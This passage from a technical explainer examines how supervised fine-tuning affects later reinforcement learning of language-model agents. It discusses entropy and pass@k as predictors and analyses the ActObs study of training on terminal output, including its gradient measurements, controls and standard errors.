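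In the simulated app, the effect depended on how hard the task was. When the target screen was two clicks away, the SFT model reached it within five attempts in 74% of cases, and reinforcement learning on single clicks lowered this to 70%. When the target was seven clicks away, the same training raised the figure from 1.3% to 3.4%, and training on whole journeys raised it to 8.3%.

### Entropy as a weaker guide

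Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Low entropy after SFT is a plausible warning sign. A policy with almost no entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so all the answers in a group earn the same reward. A policy that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.33, and with complete certainty it is 0.

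But entropy, unlike pass@k, doesn't depend on which answers are correct. A policy split evenly between a right answer and a wrong one has the same entropy as one split evenly between two wrong answers, though only the first can learn from its own successes.

Cheng and colleagues' measurements suggest that entropy after SFT is a poor predictor of how well reinforcement learning will work. Between 3,000 and 4,000 steps of SFT, the average entropy of their model's predictions fell from 0.129 to 0.071, yet reinforcement learning worked about equally well from either point. The component-skill model, with an entropy of 0.071, gained far more from reinforcement learning than a model trained on 30% of the composite questions, with an entropy of 0.072.

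### Limiting how far SFT moves the model

If too much SFT can restrict a model, one remedy is to limit how much SFT changes it. Adding pretraining text, as in InstructGPT, can do this, and so can a KL penalty, as in *PriFT* and Kaplan and colleagues' work on new facts.

Training for fewer passes limits everything the model learns, including skills it still needs. A penalty on text from outside the demonstrations could instead protect the model's other predictions while leaving it free to learn the new task, but a penalty on the demonstrated answers may slow that learning.

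Staying close to the original model isn't enough, however. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on the shortest solutions, which were most like the model's own, led to worse final results than training on a random selection. Cheng and colleagues' early checkpoint had moved least from its base model and was the worst start of the four. A method of this kind should therefore be judged by the score after reinforcement learning, because small weight changes or preserved entropy don't show that the model has learned enough.

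### Training an agent on the terminal's output

The choice of which tokens count in the loss can also affect how good a starting point the SFT model is for reinforcement learning. An agent that works in a computer's terminal writes some reasoning and a command, reads what the terminal prints, and continues. Developers normally mask the terminal's output, as they do with any other tool's output. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested including the output in the loss too, a method they call ActObs, for actions and observations.

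With $p_t$ as the probability of token $t$, and $N_a$ and $N_o$ as the numbers of action and output tokens, the loss is

$$L_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{\text{actions}} \log p_t + \lambda \sum_{\text{output}} \log p_t}{N_a + \lambda N_o}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the usual masked loss, and ActObs uses 1. Both versions mask the task prompt, so the experiment tests a loss on tool output but not on the user's request. The studies of the prompt loss weight didn't cover tool output.

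Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for one pass over 50,000 recorded sessions of DeepSeek-V3.2 acting as the agent. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They then ran 135 steps of GRPO on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with 16 attempts per task and a program that checked the result. GRPO included no loss on the terminal output.

The table shows the percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with 16 attempts at each. It includes a third version trained on the output alone for one pass and then on the actions alone for another. The ± figures are standard errors.

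| Model and SFT loss | After SFT, pass@1 | After SFT, pass@16 | After GRPO, pass@1 | After GRPO, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, actions only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 |
| 4B, actions and output together | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 ± 0.4 | 19.1 ± 1.4 |
| 4B, output first, then actions | 4.4 | 18.0 | 5.3 ± 0.4 | 16.9 ± 1.0 |
| 8B, actions only | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.2 |
| 8B, actions and output together | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 27.0 ± 1.3 |
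| 8B, output first, then actions | 8.3 | 24.7 | 11.9 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.0 |

The 4B models were almost equal after SFT, but the one trained on actions and output together gained more from GRPO. At 8B, the jointly trained model was 1.3 points behind on single attempts both after SFT and after GRPO, but with 16 attempts it went from behind after SFT to 3.4 points ahead after GRPO.

The 8B model trained on actions only is therefore better for someone who runs the agent once, while the jointly trained model is more useful when a program can try a task many times and check which attempt worked.

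Intermediate weights gave intermediate results for the 8B model. As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0 to 21.3, 22.5 and 23.6, while pass@1 fell from 12.3 to 11.4, 11.0 and 11.0. The steps are small compared with standard errors of about 1 point for pass@8, but their direction is consistent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 225 code-editing tasks, which neither stage of training had covered. SFT on terminal sessions made the 4B model worse at these tasks. The base model solved 3.0% of them in a single attempt, compared with 1.4% after training on actions and 1.0% after joint training. Reinforcement learning on terminal tasks then raised the scores to 9.7% for the model trained on actions and 13.9% for the jointly trained model. The jointly trained model ended up with the better score even though it had forgotten more during SFT. Its pass@4 after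 SFT was also lower, so even choosing by pass@4 would have meant picking the wrong model.

### The orthogonal-gradient explanation

Zhang and colleagues used 256 sessions kept out of training to compare the gradient from the action tokens with the gradient from the output tokens. They took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

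The cosine was 0.83 before SFT, so at first almost any step that improved one prediction also improved the other. It fell to about zero within 10 to 20 steps, and from then on training on the actions no longer taught the model to predict the output.

When the loss covered only actions, the output gradient grew to about 41 times the size of the action gradient, because the model had fitted the actions and not the output. When the loss covered both, the output gradient stayed at about half the size of the action gradient. The model trained only on actions predicted terminal output worse than the base model did, while the jointly trained model predicted it as well as the base model or better.

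Orthogonality alone doesn't explain why prediction of the output got worse. Let $g_a$ and $g_o$ be the action and output gradients, $c$ the cosine and $\eta$ the step size. A small step of plain gradient descent on the actions changes the two losses by approximately

$$\Delta L_a = -\eta\,\|g_a\|^2, \qquad \Delta L_o = -\eta\,c\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_o\|$$

If $c$ is exactly zero, the output loss doesn't change. But when the output gradient is 41 times as large as the action gradient, a cosine of only −0.02 raises the output loss by 0.82 for every 1 that the action loss falls. Even a negative cosine too small to distinguish from zero could therefore raise the output loss substantially over hundreds of steps. Larger steps can also raise it through the curvature that this approximation ignores.

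Zhang and colleagues argue that learning to predict terminal output also helps a model explore in reinforcement learning, because the model has to represent what a command does, and this keeps useful alternative commands probable. After GRPO, the 8B model trained jointly on actions and terminal output had higher entropy than the model trained on actions only (0.779 against 0.716) and stayed closer to its SFT version. The extra variation was mostly in the later parts of commands, such as options and file paths.

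In one task, for example, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. In one successful attempt, the jointly trained model tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes. The model trained only on actions never found a working setting in 16 attempts.

More randomness alone didn't reproduce the benefit. The model trained only on actions solved no additional tasks when the researchers raised its sampling temperature to match the other model's entropy.

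### What the controls rule out

The version trained on output first and actions second had just as much training on the output, but it didn't keep the advantage after GRPO. This is good evidence that training on the output at some point isn't enough to produce the benefit. The second pass may have erased what the model learned in the first, which would fit the gradient measurements.

Besides timing, however, the two versions differ in how much of the loss falls on actions. The sequential version had a full pass with the whole loss on actions. In joint training, the output accounts for almost half of the loss, so the model learns less from the actions in each step. This weaker imitation could explain some of the effect, much as a shorter SFT stage left the agent in the simulated app more open to alternatives.

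In another control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the terminal's output with unrelated computer logs and kept them in the loss. The 8B model's pass@1 after SFT was 7.9%, the same as with the real output, so the drop from 9.2% may come from sharing the loss with other text rather than from anything specific to the terminal. But the model's entropy was lower than with actions only, so including arbitrary text in the loss doesn't produce the more varied commands.

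In the other control, they replaced each command's output with one from a different session. Entropy rose almost exactly as it did with the correct output, but pass@1 fell to 3.7%. This is further evidence that entropy alone is a poor guide. The result is weaker evidence about the loss, because the model also read the wrong output before choosing its next command. The researchers report no GRPO results for either control, though the outcome after GRPO is what they need to explain.

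### How much the standard errors cover

For the 4B model's pass@1, the difference of 1.6 points has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.57, so it is almost three standard errors. The 8B model's advantage of 3.4 points at pass@16 is slightly less than two standard errors, and its deficit at pass@1 is also about two. The 4B model's advantage of 1.1 points at pass@16 is well under one standard error.

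Zhang and colleagues estimated these errors by keeping the 89 tasks fixed and repeatedly drawing new sets of attempts from the recorded ones. The errors therefore reflect chance in individual attempts, but not in the choice of tasks or between training runs. Resampling also can't produce a success on a task that has none recorded, so it understates the uncertainty in pass@16.

The choice of tasks matters because pass@16 with 16 attempts is the share of tasks solved at least once. At 8B, the jointly trained model solved 24 tasks and the one trained on actions only solved 21, a difference of 3.4 points. Both solved the same 19 tasks, so the difference comes from seven others, five solved only by the jointly trained model and two only by the other. If each of those seven tasks had been equally likely to go to either model, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time.

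Other results in the study also vary in ways that suggest chance. When the researchers doubled the time limit, the pre-GRPO score of the 8B model trained only on actions fell from 9.2% to 7.9%, although extra time shouldn't make an agent worse. When they used ECHO, a form of reinforcement learning that includes its own loss on the output, the 8B pattern reversed, with joint SFT better at pass@1 (11.4% to 9.6%) and slightly worse at pass@16.

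The strongest result in the study is for the 4B model on code editing, where the difference of 4.2 points is more than four standard errors and comes from more than twice as many tasks. The difference for the 8B model is only 1.5 points. Repeating both stages of training with several random seeds, as Cheng and colleagues did for their main comparison, would show whether the 4B model's larger gain came from the loss on the output or from an unusually good run.
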